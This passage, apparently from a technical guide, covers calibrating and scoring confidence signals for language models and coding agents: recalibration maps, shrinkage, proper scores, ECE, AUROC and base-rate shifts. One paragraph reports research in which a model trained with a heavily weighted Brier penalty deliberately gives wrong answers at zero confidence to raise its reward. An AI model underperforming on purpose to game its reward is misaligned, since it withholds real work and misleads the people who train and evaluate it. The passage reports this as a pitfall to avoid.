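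Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, but it can give them the same probability. In Shen's study it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five, and sometimes to one. Fewer levels leave fewer possible thresholds for deciding when to hand a case to a person. Frequency per bin can produce ties and also reverse the order of cases. Platt and temperature scaling leave the AUROC of the five ease readings at 0.651. Isotonic regression raises it to 0.659 and frequency per bin to 0.666, but both gains come from fitting the order to the same outcomes used to calculate the AUROC.

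This rule has two complications. When a model chooses among several options, temperature scaling usually uses the probabilities of all of them, so two answers with the same top probability can end up with different confidences. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* reports a group of decisions with a median confidence of 0.999 before temperature scaling. After scaling, the middle 80% ranged from 0.41 to 0.93. Using a separate map for each task type can also change how cases from different types rank against each other, which can change the overall AUROC.

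### Choosing between the maps

More flexible maps fit more patterns, including accidental ones. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares all four maps on stated confidences, fitting each on half the data and testing on the other half. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, ECE started at 0.57. It fell to 0.30 with temperature scaling, 0.15 with frequency per bin, 0.08 with isotonic regression and 0.01 with Platt scaling. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the same model's ECE started at 0.18. Platt and temperature scaling both brought it below 0.03, while frequency per bin raised it to 0.23.

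Isotonic regression often reduced ECE most in Ma and colleagues' work on mathematics problems, sometimes with only 50 cases. However, for the probabilities of answer tokens, the method they list under Platt scaling is temperature scaling, so they did not compare isotonic regression with full Platt scaling, which fits two numbers. Shen used 200 questions to fit each map and found little difference in ECE between isotonic regression and full Platt scaling. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) warns that binning and isotonic regression tend to overfit at the usual size of software benchmarks, and uses Platt scaling.

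Platt scaling is a sensible default for a few hundred cases, as long as the evaluator compares its curve with the observed frequencies. In the worked example, it gives 71% at a reading of 0.80, where 164 of 200 tasks (82%) succeeded. That gap is too large to explain by chance, and isotonic regression fits the jump in the success rate better.

The number of failures matters as well as the number of cases. Ma and colleagues found that hard datasets needed fewer examples than easy ones because they contain more confident mistakes. If a model is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 50 answers typically contains two or three errors, which is little evidence of how overconfident the model is.

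### Shrinking the estimate for a rare signal

Suppose a new alarm has fired on five of the coding agent's tasks and four of those tasks failed. The raw failure rate is 80%, but its Wilson interval runs from 38% to 96%. The agent fails on 30% of tasks overall, and the alarm could easily have reached four out of five partly by luck. Shrinkage moves the estimate towards that 30% base rate, and moves it further when there are fewer cases.

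One way to do this is to start with a prior, a distribution over the failure rates that seem plausible before any firings. A Beta(3,7) prior has the same effect as ten imaginary earlier firings with 3 failures and 7 successes. Adding the four real failures and one real success gives

(3 + 4)/(10 + 5) = 7/15 ≈ 0.47

With k failures in n firings, a base rate p₀ and a prior worth m cases, the estimate is (k + m × p₀)/(n + m). Here the five real firings get a third of the weight and the prior gets two thirds. The estimate is still uncertain, since the updated distribution, Beta(7,8), has 95% of its probability between 23% and 71%. With the same prior, the estimate for the older alarm, which had 60 failures in 100 firings, falls only from 60% to 57%.

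When firings are few, the weight m can matter more than the data. For the new alarm, a weight of 2 gives a probability of 0.66 and a weight of 50 gives 0.35. The evaluator can choose the weight by considering how much the true failure rates of comparable alarms vary. Under a Beta prior with mean p₀ and weight m, the variance of those rates is p₀(1 − p₀)/(m + 1). With a mean of 30%, a weight of 10 implies a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and a weight of 50 implies about 6.

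If there are many earlier alarms, the evaluator can estimate this spread from their records. The observed failure rates vary more than the true ones because they include sampling error, so the evaluator subtracts the variance expected from sampling before solving for m. Alternatively, the evaluator can try several weights on older cases and keep the one that best predicts later cases. Either way, the evaluator must set the weight before anyone looks at the new alarm's results, because otherwise they could pick a weight that gives the answer they want.

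### Partial pooling across task types

The same formula helps when a well-known alarm has few firings on a particular type of task. Suppose the older alarm's 100 firings break down as follows:

| Task type | Firings | Failures | Raw failure rate | Estimate with m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 50 | 27 | 54% | 55% |
| New features | 30 | 18 | 60% | 60% |
| Refactoring | 15 | 11 | 73% | 68% |
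| Migrations | 5 | 4 | 80% | 67% |

Partial pooling pulls each task type's estimate towards the alarm's overall failure rate of 60%. This avoids relying too heavily on just five migrations while still allowing for real differences between types. Migrations again have four failures in five, but their estimate is 67% instead of 47% because it is pulled towards the alarm's overall rate, which is more relevant than the agent's base rate. The four raw rates in this example differ no more than chance would explain, so the data alone would justify a larger m or even full pooling, which uses 60% for every type.

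Evaluators can pool the parameters of a map in a similar way. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* adds a penalty to Platt scaling that pulls a towards 1 and b towards 0, the values that leave confidence unchanged. For a model known to be overconfident, the a and b fitted on all its tasks would be a better target.

Pooling helps only if the groups resemble each other. Qwen2.5-7B needed a temperature of 0.97 on Shen's science questions but 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Different models also needed different corrections. Across the cases that temperature scaling could handle, the average ECE was 0.157 with one shared temperature, 0.155 with a separate temperature for each task, and 0.072 with a separate temperature for each combination of model and task.

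### Training the model to state calibrated probabilities

A developer who controls the model can change the signal itself. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward for reasoning is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome:

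reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a correct answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

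The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in two separate experiments. One used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would meet questions it couldn't reliably answer. The other experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence in the answer.

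The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness, and their accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On mathematics, ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26. The correctness-only model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on HotpotQA, so an order-preserving map could have calibrated it but could not have made it informative. The new reward raised AUROC to 0.69. Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward, since ECE was only 0.09 when the trained model skipped the written analysis.

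The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar material. The model trained on HotpotQA had an average ECE of 0.21 on six other datasets, which was better than the correctness-only model's 0.46 but still a large error. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right, had an ECE of 0.24 on those datasets. On mathematics, the classifier matched the trained model's ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 versus 0.67), but it required running a second large model.

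If the Brier penalty is too large relative to the reward for a correct answer, a model can do better by answering wrongly on purpose. If the penalty has weight k, an honest answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − k × p(1 − p). With k = 2 and p = 0.3, this is −0.12, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B. With the Brier penalty alone, accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset.

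A weight of 2 hardly changed accuracy on one mathematics dataset but reduced it almost to zero on another. On the modified HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones, as expected if the model gives up on questions it is unlikely to answer correctly. A weight of 1, as in Damani and colleagues' formula, kept accuracy close to that of training on correctness alone. The logarithmic score is riskier as a penalty because it has no upper limit, so no fixed reward for correctness can always outweigh it.

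Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that, before training, the models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. This limits reinforcement learning, which only adjusts responses that the model produces and so can rarely reward low confidence. When the researchers applied the reward of Damani and colleagues to Qwen3-8B, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. The reward was still useful, since the final model had an AUROC of 0.82 on test questions, against 0.72 for the original.

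Their remedy is to teach the model to express a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's result, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the target is 0.8 for the correct answers and 0.3 for the wrong ones. They then train on equal numbers of examples at each target level. Adding this stage reduced ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects.

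Supervised training can also replace the calibration reward. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) trains models simultaneously on their own correct solutions and on judging whether each of their solutions is correct. This reduced Llama-3-3B's ECE from 0.376 to 0.108 but raised Qwen3-1.7B's from 0.101 to 0.297. Training still made the Qwen model's confidence better at separating correct solutions from incorrect ones, raising AUROC from 0.41 to 0.64, and temperature scaling then corrected the scale, lowering ECE to 0.079.

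### Data, cost and changes to the model

| Method | Outcomes needed | Cost | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency per bin | At least 10 per bin; about 100 for a margin of 10 points | Negligible | Recount on new cases |
| Isotonic regression | Sometimes 50; more if failures are rare | Negligible | Refit the steps |
| Platt scaling | A few hundred is a reasonable target | Negligible | Refit a and b |
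| Temperature scaling | Fewest, with only one number to fit | Negligible | Refit T |
| Shrinkage | Any number, plus a base rate | Choosing and justifying the prior | Use old results as a prior with reduced weight |
| Calibration reward | 15,000 to 20,000 questions in the experiments of Damani and colleagues | Access to the model's weights and a full training run | Check again; retrain if necessary |

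Keeping an old map after a model changes can make calibration worse than using no map. Ma and colleagues fitted maps to Qwen3-4B on a set of school mathematics problems and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B on the same problems. Llama's ECE rose by 0.46 with isotonic regression and by 0.66 with the parametric map. Applying Llama's maps to Qwen did no harm, and some transfers on harder problems helped considerably, so the evaluator can't assume that an old map will help or hurt. After a model update, the safest course is to collect new outcomes and compare the old map, a refitted map and the raw confidence on cases that weren't used to fit either map.

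## Scoring a signal's calibration and discrimination

After converting a signal to probabilities, an evaluator can score them against the outcomes. Suppose the ease signal from the worked record gives a 95% chance of success when it fires and 50% when it doesn't. The agent succeeded on 80% of the tasks where the signal fired and 55% of the others, so the signal separates easier tasks from harder ones but is overconfident when it fires.

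### The Brier and logarithmic scores

For a stated probability of success q and an outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the two most common scores are:

Brier score = (q − y)²

Logarithmic score = −ln q if the task succeeds, −ln(1 − q) if it fails

The evaluator averages the Brier score or the log loss (using natural logarithms) over all cases, and lower is better for both. If a task with a stated 95% probability of success succeeds, its Brier score is 0.0025 and its log loss is 0.05. If the task fails, its Brier score is 0.90 and its log loss is 3.00.

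| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0.2100 | 0.611 |
| Ease signal, stating 95% or 50% | 0.2095 | 0.661 |
| Ease signal, mapped to 80% or 55% | 0.1950 | 0.575 |

The unmapped signal's Brier score is only 0.0005 better than the score from always predicting 70%. That difference is far smaller than its margin of error, about 0.012 for these 1,000 tasks.

Both scores are proper, so a forecaster expects to do best by stating the probability it believes. For the Brier score, the proof takes two lines. If the true probability of success is p and the forecaster states q, then

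expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the evaluator used the absolute difference between q and y instead of its square, a forecaster that believed success was 70% likely would expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 70% and a better score, 0.30, for exaggerating to 100%.

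### When the two scores disagree

In the table above, the unmapped ease signal scores better than the constant forecast on the Brier score but worse on the logarithmic score. This is because 120 tasks failed after a stated 95% chance of success, and the logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, explain such disagreements through the decisions people base on a forecast. Suppose a team gives the agent a task only if its probability of success exceeds 90%. That threshold makes sense if a failed task is nine times as bad as passing over a task that would have succeeded. With the unmapped ease signal, the team assigns 600 tasks. The 120 failures add 9 penalty points each and the 220 missed successes add 1 each, for a total of 1,300. With the mapped signal,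 no task reaches 90%, so the team assigns none and misses 700 successes, for a total of 700.

Each threshold gives a loss of this kind, and any proper score is a weighted average of these losses. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score weights a threshold θ in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a threshold of 99% gets about 25 times the weight of one at 50%. A Murphy curve plots the loss at each threshold. If one signal's curve is never above another's, that signal does at least as well on every proper score.

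When two forecasts' curves cross, their ranking can depend on the scoring rule. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare forecasts of solar flares, including one from the Korean Space Weather Agency and one from Trinity College Dublin. The Korean forecast had the better Brier score (0.184 against 0.193), but its logarithmic score was infinite, which happens when a forecast assigns zero probability to an outcome that then occurs. The Dublin forecast had lower loss at thresholds up to about 0.30, and the Korean one had lower loss above 0.50.

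They also quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that under the logarithmic score, calling a very improbable event impossible is "an unforgivable sin". This is a practical problem for language models that often state 100%. The evaluator can cap probabilities, but the cap then determines the penalty for a wrong answer stated at 100%, which is 4.6 with a cap of 99% and 6.9 with a cap of 99.9%.

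The Brier score is therefore the easier default, but it is a poor choice when small risks matter. If a task has a 1% risk of failure and the signal gives 0.01%, the expected Brier score is only 1% worse than if the signal had given 1%, while the expected logarithmic score is 65% worse.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the Brier score into parts that show whether a signal is badly calibrated or uninformative. A single score doesn't distinguish between these two problems.

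The evaluator first groups the cases by stated probability. Group k contains a share wₖ of all cases, has a stated probability zₖ and has a success rate fₖ. The overall success rate is b. The algebra in the proof above also works within a group, with fₖ in place of p, so the group's average score is (zₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ). Averaging over the groups gives

Brier score = Σ wₖ(zₖ − fₖ)² + Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)

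Because the groups' success rates average to b, the second sum equals b(1 − b) − Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)². The result is

Brier score = Σ wₖ(zₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

These terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. For the ease signal, they are:

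- Reliability: 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.80)² + 0.4 × (0.50 − 0.55)² = 0.0145
- Resolution: 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.70)² = 0.0150
- Uncertainty: 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.2100

The score is 0.0145 − 0.0150 + 0.2100 = 0.2095. The signal contains useful information, but its miscalibration cancels almost all of the benefit. Mapping 95% to 80% and 50% to 55% reduces reliability to zero and leaves resolution unchanged, so the score falls to 0.195.

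*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that other proper scores have the same decomposition. For the logarithmic score of the unmapped ease signal, reliability is 0.086 and resolution is 0.035, so miscalibration worsens the score more than the signal's information improves it. The paper also shows that recalibration can improve only the reliability term. Further improvement requires a signal that retains more information about each case.

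Suppose 400 of the 600 tasks on which the ease signal fires are bug fixes, with a success rate of 85%, and 200 are migrations, with a success rate of 70%. The mapped signal assigns all 600 an 80% chance of success. This is calibrated over the whole group but 5 points too low for bug fixes and 10 points too high for migrations. Using a separate rate for each type would reduce the Brier score from 0.195 to 0.192. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes the related point that good calibration on a whole benchmark does not guarantee good calibration on a particular topic or level of difficulty. The evaluator should therefore also check calibration within each large task type.

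### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the observed success rate against the stated probability. A calibrated signal's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. The unmapped ease signal has one point well below the diagonal (stated 95%, observed 80%) and another slightly above it (stated 50%, observed 55%).

ECE is the average vertical distance of these points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases:

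ECE = Σ wₖ|zₖ − fₖ|

For the ease signal, this is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. After mapping it is zero, which was guaranteed on these tasks because the map was built from their success rates.

ECE is not a proper score, since a signal that always reports the average accuracy gets an ECE of zero. It is also hard to estimate when readings can take many values, because the result depends on how the evaluator groups them into bins.

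The five ease readings from the previous section have an ECE of 0.091 with a separate bin for each reading, and 0.053 with two bins divided at 0.75. The second figure is lower because the agent succeeds more often than predicted at a reading of 0.40 and less often at 0.65, and these errors nearly cancel when the two readings share a bin.

More bins reduce this cancellation but leave fewer cases in each. Because ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, chance differences add up instead of averaging out. Suppose a perfectly calibrated signal states 50%, 55% and so on up to 95%, 20 times each. Its true calibration error is zero, but its expected ECE on those 200 cases is about 0.07. With 2,000 cases, it would be about 0.02. An ECE of 0.05 could therefore be due to chance in the smaller evaluation but may indicate real miscalibration in the larger one.

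Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same problem when they simulated a million samples of 200 cases each from a perfectly calibrated image classifier. The usual ECE, with 15 bins of equal width, consistently gave a large error. Bins with equal numbers of cases were less biased. They also propose a new measure, which uses as many of these equal-count bins as possible while the success rate still rises from each bin to the next. For ten real classifiers, they used each measure to choose a recalibration method, then checked whether their best estimate of the true error led to the same choice. It did for three classifiers with the usual ECE and seven with the new measure. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the new measure for all its language-model results.

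*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) proves that, for readings on a continuous scale, no estimator of squared calibration error is accurate for every possible pattern of outcomes, however large the sample. Some assumption is necessary, such as that the success rate does not jump wildly between neighbouring readings. The paper also proposes a measure that avoids bins. The evaluator sorts the cases by stated probability, multiplies each case's error (y − q) by the next case's error, and averages the products. If the signal is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average about zero. If its stated probabilities are too high in some range, the errors there tend to be negative, so the products of neighbouring errors are positive on average.

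Another approach measures how much recalibration would help. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, repeatedly fit a calibration map to four fifths of the cases and check how much it improves a score on the remaining fifth. They tested this on simulated outcomes for 176 real classifiers, so they knew the true error. Most methods that were fitted and evaluated on the same cases, using bins or curves, overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets. The new method overestimated it in 13% to 34%, and tends to underestimate it instead. Plain ECE with equal-count bins was still about as accurate for yes-or-no outcomes, so it remains a reasonable choice if the evaluator reports how many bins and cases were used.

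### Isotonic reliability diagrams

The choice of bins also affects the diagram itself. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021), 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger produce very different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Diagrams can also be unstable when the bins hold equal numbers of cases, especially if many forecasts share a value that falls on the boundary between two bins. Stated confidences are prone to this because models favour round numbers.

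Drawing the curve with isotonic regression lets the data determine the bins, because the method merges groups that are out of order. Two evaluators with the same log then get the same diagram. To show how much of the deviation could be chance, the software simulates new outcomes as if the stated probabilities were correct, and draws a band around the diagonal that contains 90% of the resulting curves. A stretch of the actual curve outside the band suggests miscalibration. The band assumes independent cases, so it is too narrow for a log with many readings per task.

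The same curve gives a decomposition of the score that is exact even when every forecast has a different value. Murphy's version leaves a remainder if a bin contains different probabilities. Miscalibration is how much the score improves when the isotonic values replace the stated probabilities. Discrimination is how much better the isotonic values score than a constant forecast of the base rate.

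| Rain forecast for Niamey | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| The ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Statistical model based only on past data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The European ensemble, which the researchers describe as world-leading, scored worse than always forecasting the base rate, which would have scored 0.244. The ensemble discriminated better than its corrected version but scored poorly because it was miscalibrated.

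Isotonic regression improves on arbitrary bins, but it doesn't remove the small-sample bias. It fits the curve to the same outcomes used to measure miscalibration, so even a calibrated signal will usually show some miscalibration.

### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination alone. To compute it, the evaluator pairs every success with every failure and finds the share of pairs in which the success has the higher reading, with ties counting as half. The worked record contains 700 successes and 300 failures, which make 210,000 pairs. The ease signal fires on the success but not on the failure in 86,400 pairs (480 × 180) and does the opposite in 26,400 (220 × 120). The other 97,200 are ties. The AUROC is (86,400 + 48,600)/210,000, or 0.643.

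A signal that either fires or doesn't has a shortcut:

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of successes on which it fires − share of failures on which it fires)

The ease signal fires on 68.6% of successes and 40% of failures. The alarm predicts failure, so failures count as its positive cases. It fires on 20% of failures and 5.7% of successes, which gives an AUROC of 0.571. The AUROC margins of error are about 0.03 for the ease signal and 0.02 for the alarm, so both signals do better than chance.

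The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties. That makes little difference if nearly all confidences are distinct, but it would give the ease signal a score of 0.411, which would make it look worse than guessing.

A low AUROC can also understate the value of a rare signal. The alarm fires on only 100 tasks, but 60% of those fail, twice the usual rate. Even if all 100 had failed, the alarm's AUROC would have been just 0.667, because it would still have missed 200 of the 300 failures.

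For a signal with many levels, AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of successes above a threshold against the share of failures above it, for every threshold. The area combines thresholds a team would use with those it never would, so two signals with the same AUROC can differ greatly at the threshold the team uses. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2023) warn against treating AUROC as a measure of overall performance, because the weight it gives to each threshold depends on the signal's own readings.

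### Success rate against the share of cases acted on

Teams often want to know how well the agent would do if they gave it only the tasks that look most promising. To find out, the evaluator sorts the cases from the highest reading to the lowest and calculates the success rate for each share of cases from the top. For the five ease readings, the results are:

| Act on readings of at least | Share of tasks | Success rate | Failures | Successes passed over |
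|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 15% | 84% | 24 | 574 |
| 0.90 | 40% | 79% | 84 | 384 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 80% | 120 | 220 |
| 0.65 | 85% | 74% | 225 | 75 |
| 0.40 | 100% | 70% | 300 | 0 |

A signal with no discrimination would give a flat line at 70%. A perfect signal would stay at 100% until the team acted on 70% of the tasks, then decline to 70% as the team acted on the tasks that fail. The ease signal's line lies between these two but much closer to the flat one. Acting on 60% of the tasks prevents 180 failures but gives up 220 successes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does.

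The left end of such a curve is the least certain because it rests on the fewest cases. The 84% in the first row has a margin of about 6 points, so the data don't show that restricting the agent to the top 15% of tasks is better than using the top 60%. Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the readings.

### Which measures to report

| Question | Measure | Ease signal before mapping |
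|---|---|---|
| How good are the probabilities overall? | Brier or logarithmic score | 0.2095 or 0.661 |
| How far are they from the observed frequencies? | Reliability term, or ECE with its bins | 0.0145, or 0.11 with two bins |
| Where are they too high or too low? | Reliability diagram | Too high at 95%, slightly low at 50% |
| How much does the signal's information improve the Brier score once it is calibrated? | Resolution | 0.015 |
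| How often does a success rank above a failure? | AUROC | 0.643 |
| What happens if the team acts only on promising cases? | Success rate by share of cases | 80% on the top 60% |

A report needs at least one proper score and one measure of discrimination, because each misses differences that the other shows. The unmapped ease signal and a constant forecast of 70% have nearly the same Brier score, although their AUROCs are 0.643 and 0.5. AUROC is the same before and after mapping, although the unmapped signal would have cost the team with the 90% threshold almost twice as much as the mapped one. A proper score also gives the source no reason to exaggerate.

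Rabanser and colleagues report the Brier score, AUROC and ECE together for their agents, but this is not yet common practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

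## Separating a signal's accuracy from the base rate

In the worked record, 80% of tasks succeed when the ease signal fires, and 60% fail when the alarm fires. Since 70% of all tasks succeed, an ease signal that fired at random would be right 70% of the time, and a random alarm would be right 30% of the time. The alarm is therefore 30 percentage points more accurate than chance, while ease is only 10 points more accurate, even though ease is right more often.

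### Likelihood ratios

A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the signal is to fire when the predicted outcome occurs than when it does not. Calculating the firing rate separately for each case removes the effect of the base rate.

| Signal | Fires when its prediction is right | Fires when its prediction is wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease (predicts success) | 480 of 700 successes (68.6%) | 120 of 300 failures (40%) | 1.71 |
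| Alarm (predicts failure) | 60 of 300 failures (20%) | 40 of 700 successes (5.7%) | 3.5 |

The 95% intervals run from about 1.5 to 2.0 for ease and from 2.4 to 5.1 for the alarm, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Bayes' rule combines a likelihood ratio with the base rate:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The odds of an outcome with probability p are p/(1 − p). Before any signal, the odds of success are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. When the ease signal fires, they rise to 2.33 × 1.71 = 4, a probability of 80%. The odds of failure start at 0.43, and an alarm raises them to 1.5, a probability of 60%.

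The absence of a signal is also evidence. Ease is absent in 31.4% of successes and 60% of failures, a ratio of 0.52, which lowers the probability of success from 70% to 55%. The absence of an alarm has a ratio of 0.85, which lowers the probability of failure only from 30% to 27%.

The alarm is the stronger evidence when it fires, but it fires on only 100 tasks. Its resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well a signal separates cases, is 0.010, compared with 0.015 for ease. Which signal is more useful depends on how many tasks a team can review. With time for 100 reviews, the team would find 60 failures by reviewing the tasks the alarm flagged, and about 45 by reviewing 100 of the tasks without the ease signal. With time for 400, it would find 180 by reviewing every task without the ease signal, and about 140 by reviewing the 100 flagged tasks and 300 others chosen at random.

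### When the base rate changes

Suppose the agent moves to harder projects and its success rate falls to 30%, while both likelihood ratios stay the same. The odds of success are now 0.43 before any signal and 0.73 when ease fires, so ease is right 42% of the times it fires. The odds of failure rise from 2.33 to 8.17 when the alarm fires, so the alarm is right 89% of the times it fires. Both signals still separate successes from failures as well as they did before, but someone who tracked only these percentages would think that ease had stopped working and the alarm had improved.

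The old calibration map is now badly wrong. It still predicts an 80% success rate when the ease signal fires and 55% when it doesn't, but the actual rates have fallen to 42% and 18%. ECE on these tasks is 0.37. The Brier score is 0.334, much worse than the 0.21 for a constant forecast of 30%. AUROC remains 0.643.

If the evaluator knows the new base rate, a formula repairs the map without retraining anything. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' rule. For an old probability p, an old base rate b and a new base rate b′, the corrected probability is

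p′ = p(b′/b) / [p(b′/b) + (1 − p)(1 − b′)/(1 − b)]

When the ease signal fires, p is 0.80, and the formula gives 0.34/(0.34 + 0.47), or 42%. The correction adds the same constant, here −1.69, to the log odds of every case, so an evaluator who uses Platt scaling needs to change only b, the number that shifts the curve.

Saerens and colleagues also give a procedure for when the new base rate is unknown, which is an instance of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts with the old base rate as its estimate, uses that to correct every probability, and takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next estimate. It repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. On the harder projects, ease fires on 49% of tasks. The first pass lowers the estimated success rate from 70% to 67%, and further passes bring it to 30%. Because ease is a weak signal, this estimate would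 have a margin of error of at least 11 points with 1,000 new tasks. Estimating the rate from a random sample of 100 actual outcomes would give a margin of 9 points.

Saerens and colleagues tested the procedure by training a neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes, then changing the proportions in the new cases. When one class made up 10% of the new cases, the procedure estimated 14.7%. Correcting the outputs raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% if the true proportion had been known. A statistical test for a changed base rate detected the change in all ten runs at every new proportion and gave no false alarms in the ten runs with no change.

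According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the procedure is certain to find the true base rate only if the classifier supplying its probabilities is completely calibrated, and the classifier must also be reasonably accurate. Temperature scaling may not calibrate the classifier well enough. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) shows that it can leave the average prediction for a class above or below the class's true share. Also correcting this bias before running EM gives the best results of the established methods.

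### When the correction fails

The formula assumes label shift, meaning that the proportions of successes and failures change but the distribution of readings within each group stays the same. The assumption is realistic when someone selects cases by outcome, such as when a medical study recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people although the disease is rare. It is less safe for an agent, whose success rate can fall for many reasons.

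Suppose the tasks stay the same but a broken tool ruins four out of every seven tasks that would have succeeded, regardless of how easy they look. The success rate again falls from 70% to 30%. Ease still fires on the same 600 tasks, but only about 206 of them (34%) now succeed. The formula would predict 42%, which is too high because the failures now include many easy-looking tasks. Ease therefore fires on 56% of failures instead of 40%, and its likelihood ratio drops to 1.22. An evaluator with some new outcomes can check for this by comparing how often the signal fires before and after the change, separately for failures and successes.

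A changing mix of tasks can have the same effect. If failures used to come mostly from migrations and now come mostly from bug fixes, the readings among failures will probably change. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* handles this by dividing each class into unknown subclasses and assuming that only their proportions change. This assumption is weaker, but it doesn't hold if a new kind of failure appears.

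Corrections of this type multiply the old probability, so they cannot change a probability of zero. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) studies systems that first narrow a long list of labels to a short one and then choose from it. If the first step drops the correct label, that label gets a probability of zero and no new base rate can restore it. In a simulation with otherwise perfect probabilities, the estimated base rates became steadily less accurate as the first step made more of these mistakes.

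### Skill scores and the choice of reference

A skill score expresses a forecast's improvement over a simple reference forecast. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines it as the gain in accuracy as a proportion of the total possible gain. Since a perfect Brier score is zero, this becomes

skill = 1 − (forecast's Brier score)/(reference's Brier score)

Always predicting 70% scores 0.21 on the worked record. Ease scores 0.195 once it is mapped to its observed success rates, which raises its skill from 0.2% to 7.1%. The alarm scores 0.200, for a skill of 4.8%.

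These figures depend on the reference forecast. Against a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, mapped ease has a skill of 22%. But a constant forecast of 70% would have a skill of 16% against the same reference, so most of the apparent skill comes from the base rate.

Meteorologists generally agree that the reference should be the most accurate naive method, as *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* notes. The usual candidates are climatology, which always gives the long-run frequency, and persistence, which predicts that current conditions will continue. A weighted combination of the two is more accurate than either. For a coding agent, comparable references are its success rate on each type of task and its result on the last attempt at the same task. A signal that is no more accurate than these references adds nothing to what the log already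 contains.

Even with a good reference, a skill score depends partly on the base rate. If the agent succeeded on 95% of tasks and ease kept the same likelihood ratios, the skill score for ease would fall from 7.1% to 1.8%, because even a well-mapped signal could barely improve on predicting success every time. Skill scores are therefore best for comparing signals on the same cases.

### Sensitivity and metacognitive efficiency

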